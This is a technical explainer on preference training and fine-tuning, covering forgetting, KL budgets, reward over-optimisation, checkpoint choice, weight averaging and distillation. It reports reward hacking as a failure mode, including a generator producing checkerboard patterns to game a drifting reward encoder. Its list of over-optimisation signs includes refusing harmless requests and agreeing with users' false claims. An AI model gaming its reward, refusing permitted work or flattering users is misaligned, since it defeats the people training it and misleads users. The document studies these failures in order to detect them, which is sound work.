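Unified models answer questions and generate images with largely the same weights, so training one ability can damage the other. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues measured this in Janus-Pro-7B, using supervised training with LoRA (*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, 2026). A KL penalty kept the adapted model close to the original, but only for the type of output being trained, text or images.

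A single run looked safe, even when it taught the model Welsh, which the model had barely known. Later runs continued training the same rank-32 adapter on anime-style images and medical abstracts, and a second sequence swapped the Welsh text and the medical abstracts. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) and MMLU accuracy.

| Stage | Welsh | Medicine | General English | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
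| Original model | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| Order A: Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 47.7 |
| Order A: then anime images | 4,634 | 140 | 230 | 47.2 |
| Order A: then medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 47.7 |
| Order B: medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 48.1 |
| Order B: then anime images | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 44.0 |
| Order B: then Welsh | 9.6 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |

After the image run in order A, the model responded to an English prompt with only blank space, yet its MMLU score had barely changed. The test compares the probabilities of the answer options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Retention tests for a unified model should therefore include free-form writing and image generation.

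The third run restored general English, so the image run had suppressed that ability without erasing it. In order A, the model's ability in Welsh was gone. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several unified models. Personalised image generation, which post-training had added, collapsed after further training, while generic image generation fell by at most 5.8 points. Behaviour learned from preferences might be as fragile, but neither study tested that.

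Lowering the learning rate did not prevent the collapse. At a fifth of the original rate, the image run still raised Welsh perplexity from 9.6 to 669, and the model learned almost nothing of the anime style. Adding a second KL penalty during the image run protected general English by keeping the model's text predictions on encyclopedia articles close to the original model's. English perplexity ended at 13.5, and the model learned the style as well as before. Welsh perplexity still rose to 169, because the original model had not known Welsh. Using a copy of the model from after the Welsh run as the reference, and including Welsh text in the penalty, might have protected Welsh too.

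The missing text penalty cannot be the only cause, since image training that started from the original model also had no such penalty and left English intact. Reusing the adapter may have contributed, because the matrix $B$ no longer started at zero in the second run. Colasurdo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from that of the total change in the weights. They also tested only one model and repeated only the image runs with a second seed.

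The encoder that calculates the reward should also stay frozen during reinforcement learning for image generation. In *LVRPO* (2026), a trainable reward encoder drifted within 1,500 steps, and the generator learned to earn high rewards by producing checkerboard patterns. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports that updating the model's own visual encoder during GRPO could distort the images, so the developers trained only the language model. Both papers based rewards on similarity scores rather than human preferences.

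### What to freeze

Evidence from preference training directly supports only the first row of this table, and that evidence comes from one model. The advice on the connector and the language model is based on evidence from supervised fine-tuning.

| Part | Starting choice for preference training | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Freeze | The model misreads details that better answers alone cannot fix |
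| Connector | Freeze | A trial run shows a gain without a loss on other visual tests |
| Attention matrices | Train | Old abilities still decline at a low learning rate |
| Feed-forward gate and up matrices | Freeze | Attention-only training gains too little |
| Feed-forward down matrices | Freeze | The required gain is out of reach without them |

Attention-only training is a cautious starting point, but the model may well learn too little, as Thinking Machines Lab found with text. Developers should compare it with training the gate and up matrices at several learning rates, using the same preference pairs and comparing at equal gains. For a unified model, they should also add a KL penalty on prompts that call for the kind of output missing from the preference data, and make a new reference copy after each stage whose results they want to keep.

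## Choosing how much reward to pursue and when to stop

Later checkpoints in a preference run usually have higher reward scores and have moved further from the reference model, but each extra nat of divergence adds less reward than the one before. At some point the score also stops tracking what people want, so the last checkpoint is often not the best.

### Why reward rises quickly and then slowly

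Suppose that the reference model's responses to a prompt have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $s$. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. For a normal distribution, this weighting raises the mean by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The gain $G$ and the divergence $K$ are then

$$G = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad K = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G = s\sqrt{2K}$$

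The first standard deviation of reward requires 0.5 nats of KL divergence from the reference model, the second another 1.5 and the third another 2.5. Early gains need little divergence because the policy can shift a little probability towards better responses while keeping nearly every response about as likely as before. Larger gains require the policy to concentrate on responses that the reference model rarely gives.

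Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the best possible gain for any distribution of rewards:

$$G = \beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi^*)\big]$$

In the earlier example with three responses, both divergences are about 0.32 or 0.33 nats at β = 1, and their sum matches the rise in expected reward from 0.70 to 1.35. When rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and this formula reduces to the square-root relation, although it has been presented as disproving that relation.

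Developers can estimate this limit before training by sampling from the reference model and weighting each sample by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, so with 1,000 samples per prompt it can reach at most 6.9 nats, and it becomes unreliable well below that.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, and both the gain and the divergence are easy to calculate. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below the chosen one. If no two responses tie, $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence is

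$$K = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. For example, a model that always gives the same response has a divergence of zero for every $n$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the proof to more realistic rewards.

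The table gives the results for normal rewards, with gains in standard deviations. The ceiling is $\sqrt{2K}$.

| n | Gain | KL, at most (nats) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.52 |

The ceiling applies to every algorithm, provided that rewards under the reference model are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof. For any positive number $t$, a general inequality about KL divergence limits the gain to

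$$G \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$.

Best-of-n reaches 91 to 93 percent of the ceiling in the table. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it also came close to their exact limit on real safety and summarisation tasks, while PPO and GRPO gained much less reward for the same KL. Much of the KL from reinforcement learning probably comes from changes unrelated to the reward.

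Best-of-n also doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot remove any of the model's abilities. If sampling four responses per prompt gives enough improvement and the extra computation is acceptable, developers may not need preference training.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better model

These gains are in the reward model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the quality that the score is meant to measure. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

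The proxy score generally kept rising while the gold score peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method, and $b$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak. For example, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the score peaks at 4 nats and is back at its starting level at 16 nats. Under the RL formula, it returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000.

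True quality can fall while the proxy score rises only if the relation between the two changes as the policy moves. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that the reward model learned from but worse beyond it. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the proxy adds independent normal noise with a variance of 0.25, then 80 percent of any rise in score is a rise in true quality. Best-of-16 would raise the score by 1.97 and true quality by 1.58, and more optimisation would keep raising both.

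Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given KL, but the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. This result concerns only the gold score, and they warn that it may be sensitive to the training settings.

The gold model cannot show where human labels fail to reflect what people want. It also does not measure abilities that the fine-tuning isn't meant to improve, so translation, for example, could decline long before the gold score peaks.

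### How much optimisation the preference data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that training on the same data four times didn't help.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

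$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

Increasing the KL budget stops helping once it exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The bounds imply that ten times as much data supports raising the budget by only about 1.2 to 2.3 nats.

In the experiments, the peak gold score grew slowly as the data increased from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit only slightly better than one in $\ln M$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 versus 0.990), so the exact form is uncertain. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered only two prompts, and some of the benefit of more data may come from more varied prompts. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples but did not train a policy. Since PPO uses KL less efficiently, developers should not use the formula to set a KL limit for PPO.

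### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested seven values of β with each of three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

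Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak KL constraints, most runs of the largest model did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other losses. A length penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent the decline in win rate.

The training statistics were little help in choosing a checkpoint. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking response pairs predicted its win rate. A fall in the chosen response's probability did not reliably indicate a problem either, since win rates at first improved as that probability fell.

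A larger gap between chosen and rejected responses can accompany worse reasoning. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models using DPO and rank-8 LoRA, with 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Pollanen measured reasoning by how much more probability a model gave to correct answers than to wrong ones. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the chosen–rejected gap and this measure on logic questions was −0.91.

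The size of that correlation is less informative than it looks because it rests on three logic questions. Pollanen also describes LLaMA's logic results as nearly flat, so the model stayed wrong overall, with only slight changes in how wrong it was. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27. Training code also usually multiplies the gap by β before logging it. If Pollanen's did, gaps from runs with different β are on different scales.

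Pollanen also calls a larger β stronger "alignment pressure", whereas in the standard objective a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model. In one experiment, Mistral did worse on logic after 200 steps at β = 0.02 and 200 more at 0.01 than after 200 steps at 0.01 alone. Training at the higher β may have done lasting damage, or the model may have done worse because it trained for twice as long. Separating the two explanations would require a run of 400 steps at 0.01.

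Yuan's study of company filings provides firmer evidence against choosing by the gap, because accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with it. As the gap (multiplied by β) grew from 1.1 to 3.1, average routing accuracy fell from 82 to 59 percent, but as the gap grew further to 6.7, accuracy rose to 64 percent.

### When a KL penalty fails

The square-root ceiling assumes that extreme rewards are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

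Suppose that a reward above $t$ occurs with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that raises the frequency of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is only

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{1 - 10^{-6}} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

Training the policy to get a reward above a million on one response in 100,000 raises the average reward just as much, with a divergence of 0.00015 nats from the reference model. If these rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy gets a huge score with almost no divergence and is no better than the reference model. But if rewards were normally distributed, giving a response 1,000 standard deviations above the mean one time in a hundred would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

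Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But independence is unlikely in practice, and Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against ordinary reward models can lower quality, as measured by gold scores.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails probably don't explain most over-optimisation, but they are still a risk to check for, and capping the reward for each response removes it.

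### Choosing a checkpoint

1. Save checkpoints throughout the run, most densely near the start. In Yuan's study, routing had already lost more than the 5-point limit at the earliest saved checkpoint, so none of the saved models was acceptable.
2. Have each checkpoint and the reference model answer the same held-out prompts. Ask people, or a judge model that played no part in training, which response is better, and check whether longer responses explain the wins.
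3. Measure KL from the original starting model and run every retention test.
4. Plot the win rate against KL and against each protected ability.
5. Discard any checkpoint that another one beats on both win rate and retention of every ability. The remaining checkpoints form the reward-drift frontier.
6. Remove those that could exceed the loss limit set before training, and choose the one with the most wins.
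7. Test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts and test items.

This example uses five invented checkpoints from one run. The limit is a loss of 3 points on either ability, and each change has a 90 percent confidence interval of ±1.5 points.

| Checkpoint | Reward score | KL (nats) | Win rate (%) | Translation (points) | Coding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 55 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
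| B | 1.0 | 5 | 60 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| C | 1.3 | 9 | 63 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| D | 1.5 | 14 | 64 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| E | 1.8 | 25 | 61 | −3.5 | −4.0 |

D beats E on everything except the reward score, so the developer rules out E. C stays on the frontier because it lost less coding ability than D, but its translation loss could be as large as 4.3 points, which exceeds the limit. D's losses are at most 2.6 and 2.8 points, so the developer chooses D. If smaller tests had widened the interval to 2 points either way, D's coding loss could have reached 3.3 points, and the developer would have had to choose B.

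The one-point difference in win rate between C and D means little. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, found a standard deviation of 1.24 points between repeated runs of a chat benchmark, compared with 0.22 on the knowledge test MMLU. If no saved checkpoint offers the right balance, averaging a checkpoint's weights with those of the starting model may produce a model that does.

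Teams don't always choose a checkpoint by the same measure. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 developers preferred a final checkpoint with better maths, coding and reasoning over ones with the highest chat scores. The AlpacaFarm developers chose their PPO model by simulated win rate. Sun and colleagues found that this model's factual precision was 5 points lower than before PPO.

### Why KL cannot make the choice alone

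KL does not measure which abilities have suffered. In the invented example, a KL limit of 10 nats would have selected C, even though D kept more translation ability at a higher KL.

The best KL also depends on the method and the reward model. PPO reaches its peak and over-optimises at a higher KL than best-of-n, and larger proxy reward models or more preference data change how far optimisation can usefully go. A KL limit copied from another training setup may therefore be far too high or too low.

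KL is more useful for comparing runs within one recipe. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL when trained against the same reward model. If a trial run peaks at 12 nats, developers can save more checkpoints around that point in the next run, then choose among them by win rate and retention.

### Warning signs of over-optimisation

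- The training reward keeps rising while a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, shows no further gain. Lambert describes an experiment from 2022 in which this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Two reward models can share the same flaws, however, so agreement between them is only weakly reassuring.
- Responses get longer, but the win rate against responses of similar length doesn't improve.
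- Stock phrases such as "Certainly!" spread, along with hedging, repeated apologies and agreement with users' false claims.
- The model refuses harmless requests. Lambert's example is a chatbot that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process.
- A handful of responses earn extreme rewards. Developers should read these first, since they may contain repeated rare tokens or some other flaw in the reward model.
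- The model repeats itself, switches language without reason or fills its answers with special characters.
- Scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU, which post-training rarely changes much, drop by 10 to 20 points. Lambert treats a drop of that size as a sign that the training set-up is broken, so developers should look for a bug before they adjust β.

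## Recovering lost abilities after training

Sometimes every checkpoint with the required preference gain has also lost too much of another ability. Developers can then mix the new weights with the old ones, or briefly train the new model to imitate an earlier checkpoint that still has the lost ability. Both methods require the earlier checkpoint, which is a good reason to save the model at the end of every training stage.

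### Averaging the old and new weights

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before preference training and $\theta_1$ the weights after it. Weight averaging picks a point on the straight line between them:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Here λ is the new model's share of the average. If training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, a λ of 0.25 puts it at 0.52. Each new value of λ requires a round of tests but no training. For a LoRA adapter that started from the reference model, averaging multiplies the adapter's contribution by λ.

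A rough calculation shows why averaging the weights from before and after preference training can undo much of the damage to old abilities while keeping much of the gain. If the loss on an old ability grows with the square of the distance from the starting weights, the averaged model keeps λ² of the damage, where λ is the tuned model's share of the average. If preference training ran until its own loss levelled off, the last part of the distance added little, so the averaged model keeps $1-(1-\lambda)^2$ of the gain.

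| λ | Preference gain kept (%) | Damage kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 94 | 56 |

Suppose that training raised the win rate from 50 to 64 percent but lowered the translation score by 5 points, and the largest acceptable drop is 3. At a λ of 0.75, this estimate gives a win rate of about 63 percent and a translation drop of 2.8 points. Real loss curves are not exact parabolas, and benchmark scores don't track loss closely. If the run stopped while reward was still climbing steadily, a λ of 0.5 would keep only about half the gain.

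### Averaging after RLHF

The best-known evidence for averaging comes from a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, on chat conversations and then trained it to be helpful and harmless, mainly through rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best response to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those responses.

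As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French kept falling. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tested only that ability early in the run would have seen no problem.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several rivals:

- stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalising the distance from the starting weights
- training with LoRA
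- penalising changes in the model's outputs (a form of distillation)
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training

Each competing method reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward. Across a range of strengths for every method, averaging had a better curve of reward against ability than nearly all the others. In separate PPO runs, it also beat KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

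They also tested replay, mixing in up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest mix, 1.6 billion tokens, covered only about 0.13 percent of the pretraining data.

Two alternatives to averaging, LoRA and a lower learning rate, needed better tests. The researchers trained LoRA at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, although its best rate is usually about ten times higher. That may be why adapters on the feed-forward layers alone learned reasonably well only at rank 512. For full fine-tuning, the comparison included only the highest of the three learning rates they had tried, so it doesn't show that averaging beats simply training at a lower rate.

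### Shared features as an explanation

Lin and colleagues suggest that averaging two models combines the different features they use. One image classifier might recognise dogs by their shape and another by the texture of their fur. A model that uses both cues is less likely to fail, because both are rarely wrong for the same image.

In their simplified theory, each model uses $n$ features, $n_o$ of which the other model also uses, and each feature fails with probability $p$. Accuracy rises with a signal strength that averaging changes as follows:

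$$(1-p)\sqrt{n} \;\longrightarrow\; (1-p)\,\frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}$$

If two models each use 20 features and share none, averaging them makes the signal 41 percent stronger. The gain falls to 26 percent if they share five features and to zero if they share all 20. This applies when the two tasks are alike. When the tasks share no categories, averaging leaves accuracy on both unchanged.

The theory covers a one-layer classifier in which averaging never hurts, so it can't explain why averaging usually lowers reward somewhat. It does make the testable prediction that averaging should help most in early layers, because they compute basic features, such as representations of words, that many tasks use.

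To test this, Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the old abilities, and the same pattern appeared after DPO and PPO. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if RLHF's changes to the early layers were mostly noise.

### A separate ratio for each group of layers

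Lin and colleagues gave each group its own λ because the groups behaved differently, but kept the mean of the three values fixed. They sampled responses from the RLHF model, kept about 2,000 with high rewards, and chose the λ values that made the averaged model most likely to generate those responses. The method does not need examples of the abilities at risk.

Using three ratios worked better than using one. Using six or nine did slightly worse than three, perhaps because the extra ratios overfitted the high-reward responses. Choosing the ratios to restore a single old ability did not solve the problem either. When the researchers fitted a separate ratio for each layer to reading comprehension, common sense hardly recovered.

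They also applied three ratios to Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The standard error of such a win rate is about 1 point on a chat benchmark of 805 prompts, so it is safer to conclude only that chat quality did not fall. The comparison did not include a model averaged with a single ratio, so it does not show how much using separate ratios helped.

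The paper recommends a ratio of 0.2 but doesn't make clear which of the two models the 0.2 applies to. Developers should try several values instead of copying that one.

### Merging at every training step

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, argue that averaging once, after training, can only trade between two fixed models. They propose to merge during training, so that later steps can adapt to the merge:

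$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + (1-\alpha)\,F\big(\Delta\theta^{(t)}\big) + \alpha\,F\big(\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

Here $\Delta\theta^{(t)}$ is the optimiser's ordinary update, and $F$ keeps a random selection of its entries and sets the rest to zero. The last term pushes the model in the direction that supervised fine-tuning moved the pretrained model. This push continues however far the model has already moved, unlike a pull back towards the supervised model.

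The table shows changes relative to ordinary DPO. "Abilities" is the average over seven categories, including maths, code and reading comprehension. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval measure chat quality.

| Model | One-off average: abilities | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Merging at every step: abilities | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | +0.2 | −0.03 | −0.96 | +0.5 | +0.24 | +0.05 |
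| Qwen1.5-7B | −0.2 | −0.28 | −1.65 | +1.1 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | −1.2 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +1.3 | +0.19 | +1.57 |

Merging at every step did better than a one-off average on all three models. But the experiment is a weak test of recovery, because ordinary DPO had not lowered average ability on any of them and had raised Qwen1.5-7B's from 57.3 to 58.4. In addition, about 70 percent of the rise in Llama's average comes from a single category, which tests whether the model switches language when it shouldn't.

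It isn't obvious why the method works. The best α for the smallest model was 5 × 10⁻⁷, so 1,000 steps add at most 0.05 percent of the supervised change. Discarding parts of each update doesn't seem to explain the benefit either, because a similar method that discards parts of the update and adds nothing raised Llama's average by only 0.2 points.

Merging at every step needs memory for a second set of weight changes, and it works with LoRA only if the supervised stage also used LoRA. It also didn't help with every loss function; with IPO, the average ability of Qwen1.5-7B fell by about a point.

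### Where averaging falls short

Averaging shrinks the wanted part of the update along with the unwanted part. In the safety experiment that compared OGPSA with other methods, averaging recovered 85 percent of the instruction-following ability that Llama had lost under DPO, but kept only 40 percent of the gain in jailbreak resistance.

Merging several specialist models raises a further problem, which Qiu (2026) examined in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. Qiu used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and five public models that other developers had trained from it, one each for logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following.

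| Model | Average over 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.7 |
| Plain average of the five specialists | 45.1 |
| TIES merge of the five specialists | 52.3 |
| TIES merge, adding one specialist at a time | 50.4 |
| One model trained to imitate all five | 49.0 |

A plain average shrinks each specialist's changes to a fifth of their original size, which probably explains its weak result. TIES keeps only the largest changes from each model. If a weight rose in some models and fell in others, TIES uses the direction with the larger total change.

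The averages were high, but when Qiu added the specialists one at a time with TIES, a safety classifier judged the merged model's responses safe on only 19.6 percent of one set of harmful prompts. Conditions were also unusually good for merging, because every specialist's weights differed from the starting model's by at most 0.5 percent. Specialists whose weights had moved further apart might merge less well.

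### Learning from an earlier checkpoint

If no average is good enough, developers can train the damaged model to imitate an earlier checkpoint that still has the ability. In on-policy distillation, the damaged model (the student) writes the text, and the earlier checkpoint (the teacher) only scores it. The student therefore learns from the situations its own writing produces. On-policy data is useful for preventing drift for the same reason.

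*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a pipeline that ends this way. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on multi-step tasks with tools, and then on general response quality. The general stage used reward models as well as rules, so it is the closest to preference training. Because optimising one goal after another can gradually wear away earlier abilities, they added a last stage:

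1. Use the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers.
2. Draw prompts from the data on which each teacher trained, and mix them.
3. Let the current model write one response to each prompt, in batches of 1,024.
4. Have the matching teacher calculate how probable it finds each token, given the prompt and the student's text so far.
5. Use the log-ratio of the two probabilities as that token's advantage, the number that tells the update how much to raise or lower its probability.
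6. Update the student with the same clipped loss as in the reasoning stage.

For token $y_t$, the advantage is

$$A_t = \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student 0.1, the advantage is ln 4, or 1.39, and the update makes the token more likely. Suppose that only one other token is possible. The teacher gives it 0.6 and the student 0.9, so its advantage is −0.41. Weighting by how often the student picks each token, the average advantage is

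$$0.1 \times 1.39 - 0.9 \times 0.41 \approx -0.23$$

which is minus the reverse KL from the teacher. The stage therefore works like a KL penalty that has an earlier checkpoint as its reference model and no reward to pull against it. Both advantages shrink to zero as the student comes to match the teacher.

Because the teacher provides the comparison that GRPO gets from a group of responses, one response per prompt is enough.

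*GLM-5* gives no scores from before and after this stage, so it doesn't show how much the model recovered. Qiu cites a smaller experiment that measured recovery. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on internal documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79, and distillation from the earlier model on unrelated prompts raised it to 83.

Zhang (2026) reviews weaknesses of this method in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*. A negative advantage makes a token less likely without indicating what should replace it. The teacher's scores can also be unreliable on text it would never have written. And because the teacher scores only what the student writes, an ability that has almost vanished from the student's outputs may return slowly. Zhang lists DeepSeek-V4 among the large models whose developers report using this kind of distillation.

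### Recovery in the middle of a pipeline

Lost abilities can be recovered before training ends. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) included a distillation stage in the training of a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. It came after reinforcement learning on instruction following and on a mixture of other tasks, and before RLHF and further training on long documents and code.

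They had noticed that each stage did its own kind of damage. Training with verifiable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its maths, while RLHF could weaken instruction following. They chose a separate teacher for each area:

- **Maths:** the checkpoint from just after supervised fine-tuning.
- **Chat:** a copy of that checkpoint that they had trained separately with RLHF.
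- **Other tasks:** a checkpoint from the reinforcement learning stages before distillation.

Distillation with maths prompts alone raised the AIME 2025 competition score from 89.9 to 92.0 percent within 30 steps, back to the teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0 percent after 25 steps. The competition has only 30 problems, so distillation's 2.1-point gain is equivalent to less than one problem.

The gains in chat were larger. In 52 steps, the score on a set of hard prompts rose from 71.5 to 85.5, and the creative writing score rose from 40.6 to 71.0. RLHF from the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. However, the 52 steps do not include the RLHF that produced the chat teacher, and much of the gain was probably new skill learned from that teacher rather than lost skill recovered.

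When Yang and colleagues ran RLHF on responses both with and without written reasoning, instruction following fell so far that later training did not fully restore it. They then ran RLHF only on responses with reasoning and used a KL penalty to protect other abilities, although most of their other training stages did not use one.

### Abilities outside the teachers' prompts

A student can match its teachers on the prompts used for distillation and still lose abilities elsewhere, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on different maths datasets, using verifiable rewards, and then distilled each copy into a fresh Qwen3-8B.

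The students reached 97 percent of their teachers' average score on the two easier maths tests. On three sets of harder competition problems, they scored 8.6 points below the original model. The teachers scored 11.4 points below it, so the students had apparently picked up much of the teachers' forgetting.

The size of this loss depends partly on how Wang and colleagues sorted the tests. They counted a test as outside the training range if any of the three teachers scored at or below 97 percent of the original model's score on it, so the teachers were almost certain to show losses on those tests. Their next experiment mostly avoids this problem by using Qwen3-32B as the teacher, a larger model that generally did better than the student on the same tests. The students still ended 3.0 points below the original model on the harder problems, so narrow prompts can cause a loss even when the teacher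 has no such loss itself.

Broader prompts helped in two experiments by Wang and colleagues. In the first, they kept the larger teacher and drew a tenth of the school maths data from a broader dataset, and the student did better than the original model on all five tests. In the second, they tried a form of replay, with the original model as the teacher for coding prompts and the specialist as the teacher for maths. This improved five of eight scores outside the training range. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8 to 67.5 percent, slightly above the original model's 65.8, while school maths fell by 0.2 points. With eight answers to each of 30 problems, the rise on AIME amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 240, so the exact benefit is uncertain.

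Distillation can also restore two skills separately without restoring the ability to combine them. A student model taught both coding and reading long documents improved at each, but its score on questions about long code stayed at 44 percent. Its two teachers scored 50 and 58 percent. Retention tests should therefore include tasks that need several abilities at once.

### Replay taught by the previous model

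Developers who add skills one at a time may no longer have the earlier specialist models. Qiu tested whether the student from the previous stage can replace them. In each stage, a new specialist teaches the current student on prompts for the new skill. In some steps, the current student instead responds to prompts for older skills, and the previous student scores those responses. Developers need to keep only the previous student and the old prompts, not answers to them.

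The table compares this with training on the five skills in turn, followed by a recovery stage similar to the one in *GLM-5*.

| Method | Models kept from earlier stages | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay or recovery | Previous student | 104 | 42.87 |
| Replay, 7 steps per stage in total | Previous student | 132 | 46.66 |
| Replay, 7 steps per stage for each older skill | Previous student | 174 | 48.95 |
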